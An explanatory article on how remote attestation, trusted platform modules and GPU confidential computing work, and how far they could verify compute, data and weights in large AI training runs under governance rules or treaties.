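# Remote attestation of code and the verification of AI training runs

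## How does remote attestation show which code a chip has loaded?

Remote attestation lets a device show a distant party which code it has loaded. The device records a fingerprint of each piece of software as it starts up. On request, it signs that record with a secret key and sends it over the network. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of the procedure, gives the example of a bank whose servers refuse to deal with any machine not known to be in a good state. Since 2020, several research groups have asked whether remote attestation could help enforce rules on training large AI models.

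*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains why a government might want rules on AI training and why it would struggle to check that developers follow them. A model trained heavily to write and run code could help criminals find and exploit software flaws. Rival companies or countries might all prefer to test their models for longer, yet each hurries because it cannot tell whether the others are being careful. An inspector cannot tell whether a model is harmful or useful by walking through the data centre, since both kinds need the same machines and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this with uranium, which the same types of centrifuge can enrich for reactor fuel or for bombs. The countries that adopted the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 gave the International Atomic Energy Agency the job of checking which. For AI training, a domestic regulator could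 do the checking, or a foreign government could do it under a treaty.

The main proposals appeared between 2020 and January 2024. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called for security features on AI accelerators. Shavit's monitoring scheme and Baker's study of the lessons of nuclear arms control followed in 2023. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published *Secure, Governable Chips* in January 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Later work has looked at other facts a chip might report, such as its location and the number of accelerators its owner has linked together (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025).

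### The vocabulary of training

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built to do the arithmetic of large models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs. Shavit distinguishes these chips from gaming cards by their fast links to one another, which let hundreds or thousands of them work on one model. The server also contains a host CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system, fetches data and sends work to the AI chips. Both the CPU and the AI chips depend on firmware, the low-level software that starts before any other and controls the hardware directly.

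A training run is a computation, usually spread over many chips, that uses large quantities of data to teach a model some task. The model itself is a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them in gradient steps. In each step the chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure the error, work out for every weight how fast the error would rise if that weight increased (the gradient), and move the weight a little in the opposite direction:

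new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. The usual unit for the total work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Rules can refer to FLOP directly. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any run above a set number of operations. Shavit also imagines compound rules, such as a limit on test performance for any model trained with more than a certain number of FLOP to write code by trial and reward.

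Attestation needs two tools from cryptography. The first, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Some files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than strings, but a good hash function makes such files impractical to find. Hash functions can become weaker over time. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, write that the designers of an older function, SHA-1, intended this search to take 2⁸⁰ attempts, but that by 2013 estimates had fallen to about 2⁶¹·⁵.

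The other tool is the digital signature. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

### From power-on to signed report

The record of loaded code needs its own hardware because software cannot reliably check itself. Osborn and Challener point out that malware running with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch the program off. Malware in firmware is even harder to find. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2026), in *Using Hardware-Enabled Security to Ensure 5G System Platform Integrity*, cite LoJax, malware discovered in 2018 that sits in a server's firmware, survives reinstallation of the operating system and goes undetected by its scans.

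On PCs and many servers, the record goes into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component with its own memory and keys. Its specification is written by the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium. The designers wanted a part that would add a dollar or less to the price of a PC, so they made the TPM passive. It only responds to commands, so another component has to send it the measurements. AI chips can have equivalent circuits built in, and according to CNAS, Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The steps below follow the TPM, which is the best-documented case.

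Attestation begins with the roots of trust, the few elements of the system whose correctness all the rest depends on. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) uses this name because their misbehaviour is undetectable, so one has to trust them. The specification divides the role among the first instructions that the CPU runs after a reset, the TPM's shielded memory, and the TPM's signing function. Osborn and Challener add that the first instructions should be completely write-protected. Otherwise an attacker could replace them with code that loads the wrong software and sends the TPM the hashes of the right software.

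Those first instructions hash the next component and send the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM before letting the component run. That component then measures its successor in the same way, and so on up to the operating system. A malicious bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) could send the TPM false hashes for everything that comes after it, but it cannot change its own measurement, because the TPM received that before the bootloader ran.

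The TPM holds the measurements in special registers, each the size of one hash. Software cannot write a value into these registers directly. It can only ask the TPM to extend one, and the TPM then computes

new = H(old || H(component))

where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. One register can absorb any number of measurements this way.

Take a machine that starts in three stages: firmware A, bootloader B and operating-system kernel C. The register starts at zero, r₀ = 0, and the boot produces:

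- r₁ = H(r₀ || H(A))
- r₂ = H(r₁ || H(B))
- r₃ = H(r₂ || H(C))

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so suppose the three components have measurements 12, 45 and 78, and a toy rule replaces the outer hash. The rule multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, divides the result by 101 and keeps the remainder. Someone then alters the bootloader, which changes its measurement to 46.

| Stage | Measurement, original | Register, original | Measurement, altered | Register, altered |
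|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Bootloader | 45 | 28 | 46 | 29 |
| Kernel | 78 | 72 | 78 | 79 |

The kernel is identical in both boots, but the final value differs because each register value is used to compute the next. The order of loading also matters. Loading the original bootloader before the firmware would give 44.

The real rule uses a cryptographic hash because the toy rule is easy to work backwards. An attacker with the altered bootloader could calculate that a kernel with measurement 71 brings the register to 72 again, since 7 × 29 + 71 = 274 and the remainder is 72. With SHA-256, no one knows a way to solve for the missing input, and blind search would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. As a result, software can add a measurement but can never remove one, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*. Only a restart clears the record, and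 it also runs the first instructions again.

The register's final value is hard to interpret on its own, because any change during boot produces a completely different value. The machine therefore also keeps a log of each measurement. The log needs no special protection, because a remote party can apply the formula to the logged measurements and compare the result with the register, and an altered log will not match. The remote party can then read the entries in order to find where the boot first departed from known software. Entries after that point can't be trusted, because unknown code made them.

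Next the record has to reach the party that checks it, the Verifier, in a form that nobody can forge or reuse. The Verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The TPM joins it to the register values, hashes the result and signs the hash:

report = Sign(private key, H(registers || nonce))

Without the nonce, an owner could save a report from when the machine ran approved code and resend it after loading something else. The nonce shows that the signature is new, but Birkholz and colleagues note that it does not show when the measurements were taken. The TPM may have received them at a boot long before the Verifier asked, and the machine's state may change just after the report is sent.

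The owner of a machine can ask its TPM to sign things, and so might write a false report and try to have the TPM sign it. TCG prevents this with a restricted attestation key and a fixed header that begins every report the TPM generates from its own registers. When outside software gives the TPM a message to hash, the TPM checks the first few bytes. If they match the header, the TPM withholds the ticket needed to sign the message with the attestation key. Any message that has the header and is signed with this key must therefore have come from inside the TPM.

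The Verifier also needs to know that the key belongs to real hardware and not to a program imitating it. The manufacturer therefore signs a certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to a genuine TPM, whose matching private key exists only inside the device. The TPM usually signs its reports with a separate attestation key, because a single permanent key would let anyone link all of a user's activity. A certificate authority connects the two keys by encrypting a challenge that only the certified TPM can decrypt, and the TPM releases the answer only if it also holds the attestation key. A further certificate, from the maker of the computer, identifies which physical machine contains the TPM, so the Verifier can check that a genuine report came from the server of interest and not from another machine.

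Finally, the Verifier compares the reported measurements with its reference values, which are hashes of acceptable software. Bartock and colleagues built the whole chain into a working 5G network at a laboratory of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each server measured its boot and sent the values to an attestation server, which compared them with an allowed list. The scheduling software then placed sensitive network functions only on servers whose values matched. A mismatch can come from an attack or from a legitimate firmware update that nobody added to the list, and telling these cases apart takes forensic work.

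### Secure boot, measured boot and protected environments

The process described so far is measured boot, which does not block any code from running. If someone alters the bootloader in the example above, the machine starts as usual and the register ends at 79. TCG's stated philosophy is that a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, so long as it reports that state accurately.

In secure boot, as *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* describes, the firmware checks the next component against its policy before running it, typically by looking for an approved signature. A component that fails the check does not run, so the altered bootloader would halt the machine. Osborn and Challener rate measured boot as much more comprehensive than secure boot. That seems right for a distant party, because secure boot by itself produces no report to read, and an old version with a known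 flaw can still have a valid signature. A machine can do both. The design that CNAS sketches for AI chips has a security module that blocks the chip from operating unless its firmware and software are valid and up to date, and it also offers remote attestation.

Both kinds of boot deal with code as it loads, while a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects code after it has loaded. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change. Attestation lets an outsider learn what is inside. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships an encrypted machine-learning model to customers. The TEE on the customer's device sends an attestation report to the manufacturer's server, which releases the decryption key only after checking the report. The customer can then use the model but not copy it. CNAS sees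 the same property as useful for oversight, since a Verifier could trust information from a TEE while the chip's user keeps sensitive data private. It is much harder to establish whether this holds for a whole training run on thousands of AI chips.

### Who checks whom

RFC 9334, announced in January 2023, supplies common names for the parties in remote attestation. Its formal status is informational, although people often call it an internet standard, and it defines roles and messages without fixing any data format. The Attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The Verifier appraises that evidence against reference values and a policy. The Relying Party uses the Verifier's result to decide, for example, whether to admit a laptop to a network. An Endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign. A Reference Value Provider, often also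 the manufacturer, supplies the reference values.

One organisation can fill several roles, and several devices can combine into one Attester. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large router in which each slot measures its own boot and a main slot collects the reports and sends them on. A server whose host CPU gathers reports from several AI chips would have the same structure.

The Verifier's result can reach a Relying Party by two routes. In the "passport" arrangement, the device obtains the result from the Verifier and shows it to any number of Relying Parties. In the "background check" arrangement, the device gives its evidence to the Relying Party, which forwards it to the Verifier and gets the result back. The choice could matter in a treaty because raw evidence reveals a lot about a machine, including any weak firmware an attacker might target, whereas the result can be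 as short as a yes or a no. Under the passport arrangement, a single inspectorate could see the evidence while governments saw only the results.

Shavit's terms partly overlap with those in RFC 9334. In Shavit's scheme, the Verifier is a government or an international body, and the Prover is the company or state that trains the model and wants to show that it followed the rules. The Prover owns the device that RFC 9334 calls the Attester, and Shavit assumes that this owner may well cheat if it can still appear compliant.

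### What the signature depends on

Remote attestation depends on the signing key being secret, because anyone who has the key can sign any report. In the 5G laboratory, the network operator was checking its own servers and had no reason to cheat. A Prover, however, has physical possession of the chips and may have a motive to extract their keys, and CNAS warns that makers do not typically design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Keys can also leak before the chip is sold. If a factory generates them on outside equipment and copies them in, that equipment and every step of the path need protection; a key that the device generates internally and never exports is safer. A large quantum computer could also derive the private keys commonly used today from their public keys. In March 2026, the TCG consortium announced in *New spec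 implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026) that attestation keys can now use ML-DSA, a signature scheme meant to resist this.

The manufacturer must also be honest. If it kept copies of its chips' keys, or certified a key that sits outside any chip, it could fabricate reports that no Verifier could tell from real ones. This is a remote worry for a company managing its own laptops, but a serious one between states. Osborn and Challener reported in 2013 that Russia banned TPMs, and that China required its own cryptographic algorithms in commercial products and had developed its own version of the module. Neither government was content to use the standard module, and a treaty that relied on certificates from one country's chip makers would have to overcome the same reluctance.

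Finally, the reference values have to be right. A match shows that the loaded code is identical to code on the list, but not that the code should be on the list. TCG notes that reputable suppliers sometimes ship software with security holes, so a Verifier may want to record both a component's hash and its signer's identity in order to ask the supplier whether it has withdrawn that version. For AI chips, somebody would have to examine the firmware, confirm that the published hash belongs to the version they examined, and repeat this for every update. A foreign inspector without access to the source code would again have to trust the maker.

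## Why does knowing the code not show what was trained?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. The company itself reports how much compute it used. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found no independent technical check that a reported figure is accurate, or that a company has disclosed all its relevant runs.

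Remote attestation looks like a natural candidate for such a check, because the evidence comes from the hardware and is hard to forge. However, the evidence concerns which code a chip loaded, and the rules mostly concern other things. Shavit lists what a Verifier might want to find out about a run:

- the total computation
- the contents of the training data, for example whether a text dataset includes code for exploiting security flaws
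- the settings, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)
- the finished model's scores on tests of its abilities

The scores mean little unless the Verifier tests the weights that the run produced, since a Prover could hand over a weaker model. Other rules might apply during training, such as a requirement to stop and test the model at regular intervals. A Prover could also follow every rule in one run but break them in another that it doesn't disclose.

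| Claim | Evidence the Verifier needs | What attestation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The run used no more than X FLOP | A count of operations from every chip in the run | The identity of each chip's firmware, but no count |
| The run produced these weights | A chain of evidence from the starting weights to the final ones | The identity of the training program, if the machine measures it |
| The run used this data and no other | Hashes of the data that the chips processed, and a way to examine the contents | Nothing, unless the machine also measures the data files |
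| The Prover kept the rules during the run | The settings, and a record of events such as safety tests | Evidence that the loaded program contained a required check, but not that the check ran |
| No other run took place | An account of all the working time of all the Prover's chips, including hidden ones | The identity of the firmware on known chips |

### Seven hours or 290 days on the same firmware

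Suppose a Prover has 10,000 AI chips and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, a realistic rate for an H100 in a large training run. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed:

- 10²³ FLOP takes 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours
- 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
- 10²⁶ FLOP takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

The shortest run is a hundredth of the EU threshold and the longest is ten times the threshold, but the chips can use the same firmware for both, in which case their measurements are also the same. The toy register that ended its boot at 72 would still hold 72 after 290 days of training. The Verifier cannot tell which of the runs took place, even though the firmware is genuine, the signature is valid, and the Prover has not tampered with anything.

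Even a trustworthy total of the whole cluster's compute would not show what was trained. The cluster could have used 10²⁶ FLOP over 290 days to train one very large model, or twelve separate models at about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, all under the threshold. The chips might also have trained nothing and spent the time on inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

### What a measurement leaves out

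Once the TPM has a program's hash, nothing the program does changes that hash, whether the program stops after a minute or repeats a loop for months.

The firmware of an AI chip also has very little to do with any particular model. The chip receives its work as kernels, small programs for operations such as multiplying two matrices, and it runs them for weather simulations and language models alike. A Verifier could have the host measure the training program as well, but this is of limited help because training programs are general tools too. They typically read the size of the model, the number of steps and the location of the data from a settings file, so someone can change the number of steps from 25,000 to 25 million without changing the program.

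Hashing the settings and the data too would establish which files the program opened, but a hash does not reveal what a file contains, and the Prover may regard the contents as a trade secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, also warn that a Verifier cannot assume that whatever enters a cluster is the training data and whatever leaves it is the trained weights. A Prover could hide the real data inside harmless-looking files and send the weights out in disguise. It could also have the cluster generate the training data itself, so that no dataset arrives from outside.

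Each report also covers only one chip at one moment. If a Verifier asked each of the 10,000 chips for a report every hour for 290 days, it would receive about 70 million reports, and all of them could match the reference values without containing any information about the work done between reports. If it asked only once a day, a Prover could restart the chips with different firmware, complete the seven-hour run and restore the approved version before the next request, unless secure boot prevented it.

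Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to show that firmware stays in place the whole time. An update could remove the option to turn off secure boot. A hardware counter could record every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware, so that a swap leaves a permanent trace. The Verifier could also send requests at random times and demand fast answers, though this may be impossible if the data centre has no outside connection for security reasons.

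Valid reports also don't show how the chips worked together. A Prover could connect reporting chips to unmonitored ones, which could then exchange data without logging it. Baker and colleagues propose that each monitored chip check its neighbours for a certificate signed by the Verifier before working with them.

### Earlier attempts to attest more than code

Researchers in trusted computing, the field that produced the TPM, encountered this problem long before anyone proposed rules on AI training. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected that a remote party wants to know how a program behaves, but attestation certifies only which file is running. The remote party has to trust the vendor's claims about what that file does. Attestation also happened only once, at the start of an exchange, and did not cover the program's later state or its inputs. Software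 updates added to the difficulty. If a program has ten optional patches, users may be running any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, or more if the order of installation matters.

An alternative, semantic attestation, puts a trusted virtual machine, of the sort that runs Java programs, between the operating system and the program. The virtual machine carries out the program's instructions one by one, so it can examine the code and also watch what the code does. Ordinary attestation covers all the software up to and including the virtual machine, which then checks whatever property the remote party asks about and reports the result.

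Haldar and colleagues tested this on a simple file-sharing network, where dishonest users could flood a victim with traffic by sending false addresses. The server sent each user's virtual machine a small program that made sure outgoing messages gave the user's own address and offered only files the user had. An exchange of 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without the checks.

A second prototype, closer to AI training, was based on GIMPS, a volunteer project that splits the search for very large prime numbers among many computers. The server had each virtual machine run tests of speed and numerical accuracy, and could use the results to decide which calculations to assign. These tests show that a computer can do the work, but not that it later did the work it received, which a Verifier of training would need to know. The approach also depends on portable code such as Java's, which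 keeps a lot of information about a program's structure. Haldar and colleagues considered native code, which is compiled for one type of processor, too low-level to analyze this way, and AI chips run native code. Their prototype also had no trusted hardware, so its chain of certificates began with the operating system.

Sadeghi and Stüble (2004) worried in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that if a seller of films can see exactly which software its customers run, it can refuse to serve anyone who uses Linux. They proposed that a machine attest only to a property, such as strict separation between the programs running on it. A trusted third party would evaluate different configurations and certify which ones have the property. Bechtold (2005) noted in *Property-based Remote Attestation* that semantic attestation also avoids revealing the detailed configuration, but Sadeghi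 and Stüble's proposal does so by translating between properties and configurations.

Property-based attestation could be attractive under a treaty because a state could show that its firmware meets an agreed standard without revealing the details. But someone still has to establish that a configuration has the property, which Sadeghi and Stüble conceded is difficult in practice, if not impossible. The property must also still hold after startup. Even then, it describes the machine rather than any particular training run, so the seven-hour run and the 290-day run would both take place on chips with the same certificate.

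Control-flow attestation follows a program while it runs. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, wanted to detect attacks that leave the program file intact. An attacker may exploit a memory error to make a program jump between pieces of its own legitimate code, in an order that produces malicious behaviour. The hash of the file stays the same, so ordinary attestation succeeds. C-FLAT therefore hashes the path that the program takes:

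new = H(old, current block)

A block here is a stretch of instructions that ends in a branch. The hash is built almost the same way as the value in the TPM's register, but it records the order of execution instead of the order of loading. A separate trusted part of the processor computes the hash and signs the final value. Because a loop would otherwise produce a different hash for each number of repetitions, C-FLAT measures the loop body separately and reports how often each path through it ran.

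Abera and colleagues tried this on the software of a medical syringe pump. In one attack, they changed the variable that controls the dose. The program followed a permitted path, but the pump dispensed the wrong amount of liquid. The number of loop repetitions in the report revealed the attack.

A similar count would be useful for a training run. If the Verifier knew the number of gradient steps and the operations in each step, it could multiply them to get the total FLOP. But changing the data usually wouldn't change the path the program takes. The program loads a batch, computes the gradient and updates the weights in the same order whether the batch contains medical textbooks or code for breaking into computers. Abera and colleagues excluded attacks that alter data without altering the path, and left them to future work.

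The programs used to test C-FLAT are also far smaller than the software used for training. The syringe program has 13,000 instructions, and a second test used a soldering-iron controller with 70,000. Linux, which is only one layer of the software on a typical AI server, has millions of lines of code. The Verifier has to work out the permitted paths in advance, and their number grows very quickly as programs become more complex.

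*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system for AI agents that share a computing cluster. An agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks with some independence. AEGIS attests whether the actions it observes stay within limits derived from the agent's authorised job. Like the virtual machine of 2004, it adds a trusted observer whose findings a remote party can rely on.

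### A trusted program that keeps the record

Most later designs for verifying training with features on the chip use this idea of a trusted observer. Attestation cannot show directly that a run used a certain dataset, but it can show that a chip loaded a program whose job is to record the dataset. The argument has four steps:

1. An attestation report shows that the chip loaded program P and that P is still in place.
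2. Someone has examined P and established that it records an event only if the event happened.
3. The record carries a signature that only P could have obtained on that chip.
4. Therefore the recorded event happened.

A verifier who trusts the code can therefore trust what it records about the run. The program might count operations or take weight snapshots, which are copies or hashes of the weights at particular moments. It might also produce what Baker and colleagues call a workload certificate, a signed statement that a particular model came from particular code and data.

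Existing hardware already supports the signature in step 3. SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors, isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the server. (This is a complete simulated computer with its own operating system, unlike the Java kind.) *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that each attestation report joins the measurement of the software loaded into the virtual machine to data that this software chooses when it requests the report. A recording program could use that space for a hash of its record and the Verifier's nonce:

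report = Sign(private key, H(P) || H(record || nonce))

The processor signs whatever the software supplies, so the signature shows that the record came from P but not that it is true. If P let the Prover type in any number of FLOP, the report would be just as valid. The truth of the record depends entirely on step 2, and therefore on what P can observe directly.

Weights, data and intermediate results are hard to tell apart on an AI chip because they are all numbers in memory. In the design that Baker and colleagues outline, the Prover must declare whether a job is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the weights and the data. The system software then looks for signs that the declaration is false. For example, chips regularly combine their results during training in an operation called all-reduce, which normally involves the weights. Memory that is declared to hold weights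 but never shows this pattern would look suspicious. A Prover could try to imitate the pattern, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such imitation as an unsolved research problem.

The examination in step 2 also has to cover bugs, because the measurement of P will not change if the Prover exploits a memory error to make P skip an entry. This is a good reason to keep the recording program small, since people can examine a few thousand lines far more thoroughly than a whole operating system.

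A Prover can also hide a run by withholding its certificate. Suppose a cluster carries out twelve runs, and P produces an accurate certificate for each. The Prover deletes one and presents the other eleven, all with valid signatures. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued or begun. The Verifier requests the count with a fresh nonce and gets twelve, one more than the Prover presented.

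Another suggestion is to have every certificate state the chip-hours used and to compare the sum with the total available. In the example, 10,000 chips provide about 70 million chip-hours in 290 days, and the run of 10²³ FLOP needs about 70,000 of them, or 0.1%. To notice that this run was missing, the Verifier would have to account for the cluster's time to within 0.1%, but faults, maintenance and idle periods could easily take up more than that. A missing run of 10²⁵ FLOP would leave a gap of 10%, which is much harder to attribute to these causes.

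### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues organise verification around declarations. Organisations with large numbers of AI chips would report which clusters they own and what they use them for. The reports on use would include weights, data and training code, so the Verifier would need technology to test these without being able to copy them. To show that all large-scale use of AI chips complies with the rules, the Verifier then has to establish that the declared uses comply and that there are no large undeclared uses.

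Each half can fail in two ways, which gives the Verifier four questions:

- Did the Prover really carry out the work it declared?
- If so, does that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared clusters do anything else of significant size?
- Are there large clusters that the Prover never declared?

The claims about operations, weights and data fall under the first question. Baker and colleagues think that workload certificates could eventually answer the first three, if the hardware is secure enough and the disguise problem can be solved.

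An honest declaration can still describe a violation. A company might declare a training run and hope that the Verifier overlooks prohibited biological data in it. An accurate declaration may also cover only part of what a chip did. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran hidden training as a second process on a chip that was doing inference as declared, using capacity that the inference left spare.

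The framework covers only large-scale use, which Baker and colleagues define roughly as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. This definition excludes the seven-hour run but clearly includes the 290-day run. It keeps inspectors away from small users, but a Prover could split a prohibited run between a declared cluster and a hidden one, keeping each part below the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest stricter limits for the separate checks, such as half the overall limit.

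A Prover that wants to cheat will target the weakest check. If inspectors would detect 95% of violations on declared clusters but only 30% of hidden clusters, a careful Prover will build a hidden cluster, and the chance of detection is about 30%. Researchers can still work on one part at a time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework for a device that records a data centre's outside traffic. The paper covers the accuracy of declarations and the undeclared use of known clusters, but not hidden clusters.

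Attestation alone cannot find hidden clusters, because a Verifier can only request reports from chips it knows about. Shavit's scheme would therefore track chips through the supply chain, so that a Prover cannot secretly buy more and understate its total. Once the Verifier knows how many chips the Prover has, it can try to show that the Prover carried out no prohibited training runs, partly by establishing which runs took place.

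## Can a protected environment certify a whole training run?

The most direct way to establish what a training run did is to carry it out inside a TEE. The program in the TEE hashes the data, the settings and the finished weights, then has the hardware sign the hashes together to produce a workload certificate. Because the TEE is isolated, the machine's owner cannot change the hashes before the hardware signs them.

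### Making and checking a certificate

Suppose a program P both trains a model and keeps the record. A certificate then comes about in six steps:

1. The hardware measures P as it loads, which gives H(P).
2. P reads the settings S, including the random seed, and hashes them. It also hashes the starting weights W₀, which it either generates from the seed or takes from an existing model.
3. P reads the dataset D piece by piece and hashes each piece.
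4. P trains the model and hashes the finished weights W₁.
5. P joins the hashes into a record, R = H(S) || H(W₀) || H(D) || H(W₁), and hands the hardware H(R || nonce), where the nonce comes from the Verifier.
6. The hardware signs H(P) and that hash together.

In step 3, the dataset usually sits on disk, outside the TEE. If P hashed it at the start and read it again during training, the Prover could replace the files in between. P can prevent this by keeping a list with one hash for each piece of the dataset and using the hash of the whole list as H(D). Whenever P loads a piece for training, it hashes the piece again and stops if the result differs from the list. This adds little computation. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. One processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would take about 17 hours, and a large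 cluster has thousands of cores.

The Verifier checks the signature and H(P) as it would for any attestation report, and recomputes H(R || nonce) from the record. Finally, it hashes the weights that the Prover presents for testing and compares the result with H(W₁), so a Prover that hands over a weaker model fails the check.

The record includes the starting weights because a Prover could otherwise disguise one long run as several short ones. Twelve consecutive runs of about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP are each under the EU threshold, but together they train a single model with 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold. A Verifier can detect this from the certificates, since each run after the first starts from weights with the same hash as the previous run's finished weights. The Verifier can follow the chain back to a run that began with random weights. If the chain ends at a trained model with no certificate,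 the Prover has to explain how that model was trained.

A valid certificate therefore shows that P turned W₀ into W₁ using the data and settings with those hashes. It does not show that the data match their label, since H(D) reveals nothing about the contents. A second attested program, Q, could search the dataset for forbidden material and get a signature on H(Q), H(D) and its answer. If H(D) is the same in both certificates, Q searched the data that P used for training. Baker and colleagues suggest certifying safety tests in much the same way, with the finished model in place of the data. The answer's reliability depends on Q, because a Prover could encode forbidden text so that Q misses it and P decodes it later. The certificate also contains no information about any chip outside the TEE.

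### Graphcore's trusted extensions

When Brundage and colleagues looked into TEEs in 2020, CPUs had them but AI accelerators, which are much faster at training, did not. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes a TEE that Microsoft Research and the chip maker Graphcore built into Graphcore's IPU accelerator. They intended it for several organisations that want to train a model together without showing one another their data.

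The root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the circuit board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). When it first powers up, it generates a random secret that never leaves it, so even Graphcore does not know the secret. At every start, the CCU combines the secret with the hash of the next layer of firmware:

new secret = KDF(old secret, H(next firmware))

The CCU's signing key comes from the output of a key derivation function (KDF), which is one-way like a hash function. Altered firmware gets a different key and so does not have the one the approved version used, whereas on a TPM it would produce a different measurement signed with the same key.

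Before a job starts, the model's developer compiles the training program and encrypts it, and each data provider encrypts its data. The host computer, which nobody has to trust, stores the encrypted files. The CCU switches the IPU into a trusted mode, which shuts the host out of the chip's memory, and signs a report on the chip's configuration and the job. The developer and the data providers check the report and only then send the CCU their decryption keys. Circuits on the chip decrypt the code and data as they enter and encrypt the trained model as it leaves. Each block of up to one kilobyte has a number and an authentication tag, so the job halts if the host alters, repeats or reorders the blocks.

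The IPU suits this purpose well because its compiler decides in advance which core does what and when data moves. A hash of the compiled program therefore covers everything the chip will do with the data. On a GPU, software on the host CPU keeps sending new work throughout the run, so that software needs checking too. Vaswani and colleagues suggest that parties who distrust one another each compile the program themselves and compare the results. A Verifier could do this too, but only if the Prover let it see the source code.

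The CCU signs its report before training begins, so the report cannot include a hash of the finished weights. A workload certificate would need a second signature at the end.

Vaswani and colleagues measured the overhead on image-recognition networks of three sizes. Training the largest took 1,123 seconds in trusted mode and 1,089 without it, a difference of 3%. For the smallest network the overhead was 58%, far above their headline figure of less than 5%. Almost all the extra time went into setting up the encryption circuits. The engineers attribute this to unfinished firmware and expect the setup time to be negligible in runs that last days or weeks. Even with the overhead, the protected IPU trained 13 to 17 times as fast as a 48-core virtual machine on an AMD server processor with SEV-SNP.

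The prototype ran on a single IPU and did not encrypt the links between IPUs. In a large run, chips exchange gradients at every step, and anyone with access to unencrypted links could read or change those gradients.

### From one GPU to a rack

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing, the industry's name for running work inside TEEs, to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU joins an existing TEE on the host CPU, a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the virtual machine agrees on a session key with the GPU, and programs can run only after the GPU has passed attestation. Data then travels encrypted between the CPU and GPU. NVIDIA also switches off the GPU's performance counters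 in this mode because a spy could use them to infer what the chip is doing, so a Verifier can't use them to measure training either.

Confidential computing on GPUs now supports work on several GPUs at once. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet do so, but Ansari was relying on a 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues.

NVIDIA first extended protection to servers with eight Hopper GPUs through a mode called Protected PCIe. According to NVIDIA's announcement, one virtual machine contains all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, and attestation covers the switches too. However, NVIDIA left NVLink, the high-speed connection between the GPUs, unencrypted to keep the system fast.

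The next generation, Blackwell, has dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink at close to full speed, but in August 2025 NVIDIA's release notes still limited the B200 to one GPU per virtual machine. Later, in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirmed that eight B200s were working together with full encryption. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for multi-GPU use. For the container software that this page covers, every GPU in a server must belong to the same protected virtual machine, which would leave none free for unrecorded work.

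The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA presented at CES 2026, extends protection to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA calls the rack a "unified security domain", but the term does not necessarily mean one virtual machine with one attestation report.

| NVIDIA system | GPUs in one protected environment | NVLink encrypted? | Environments needed for 10,000 GPUs |
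|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, single-GPU mode | 1 | Not used | 10,000 |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | No | 1,250 |
| B200 or B300 | Up to 8 | Yes | 1,250 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Yes | 139 |

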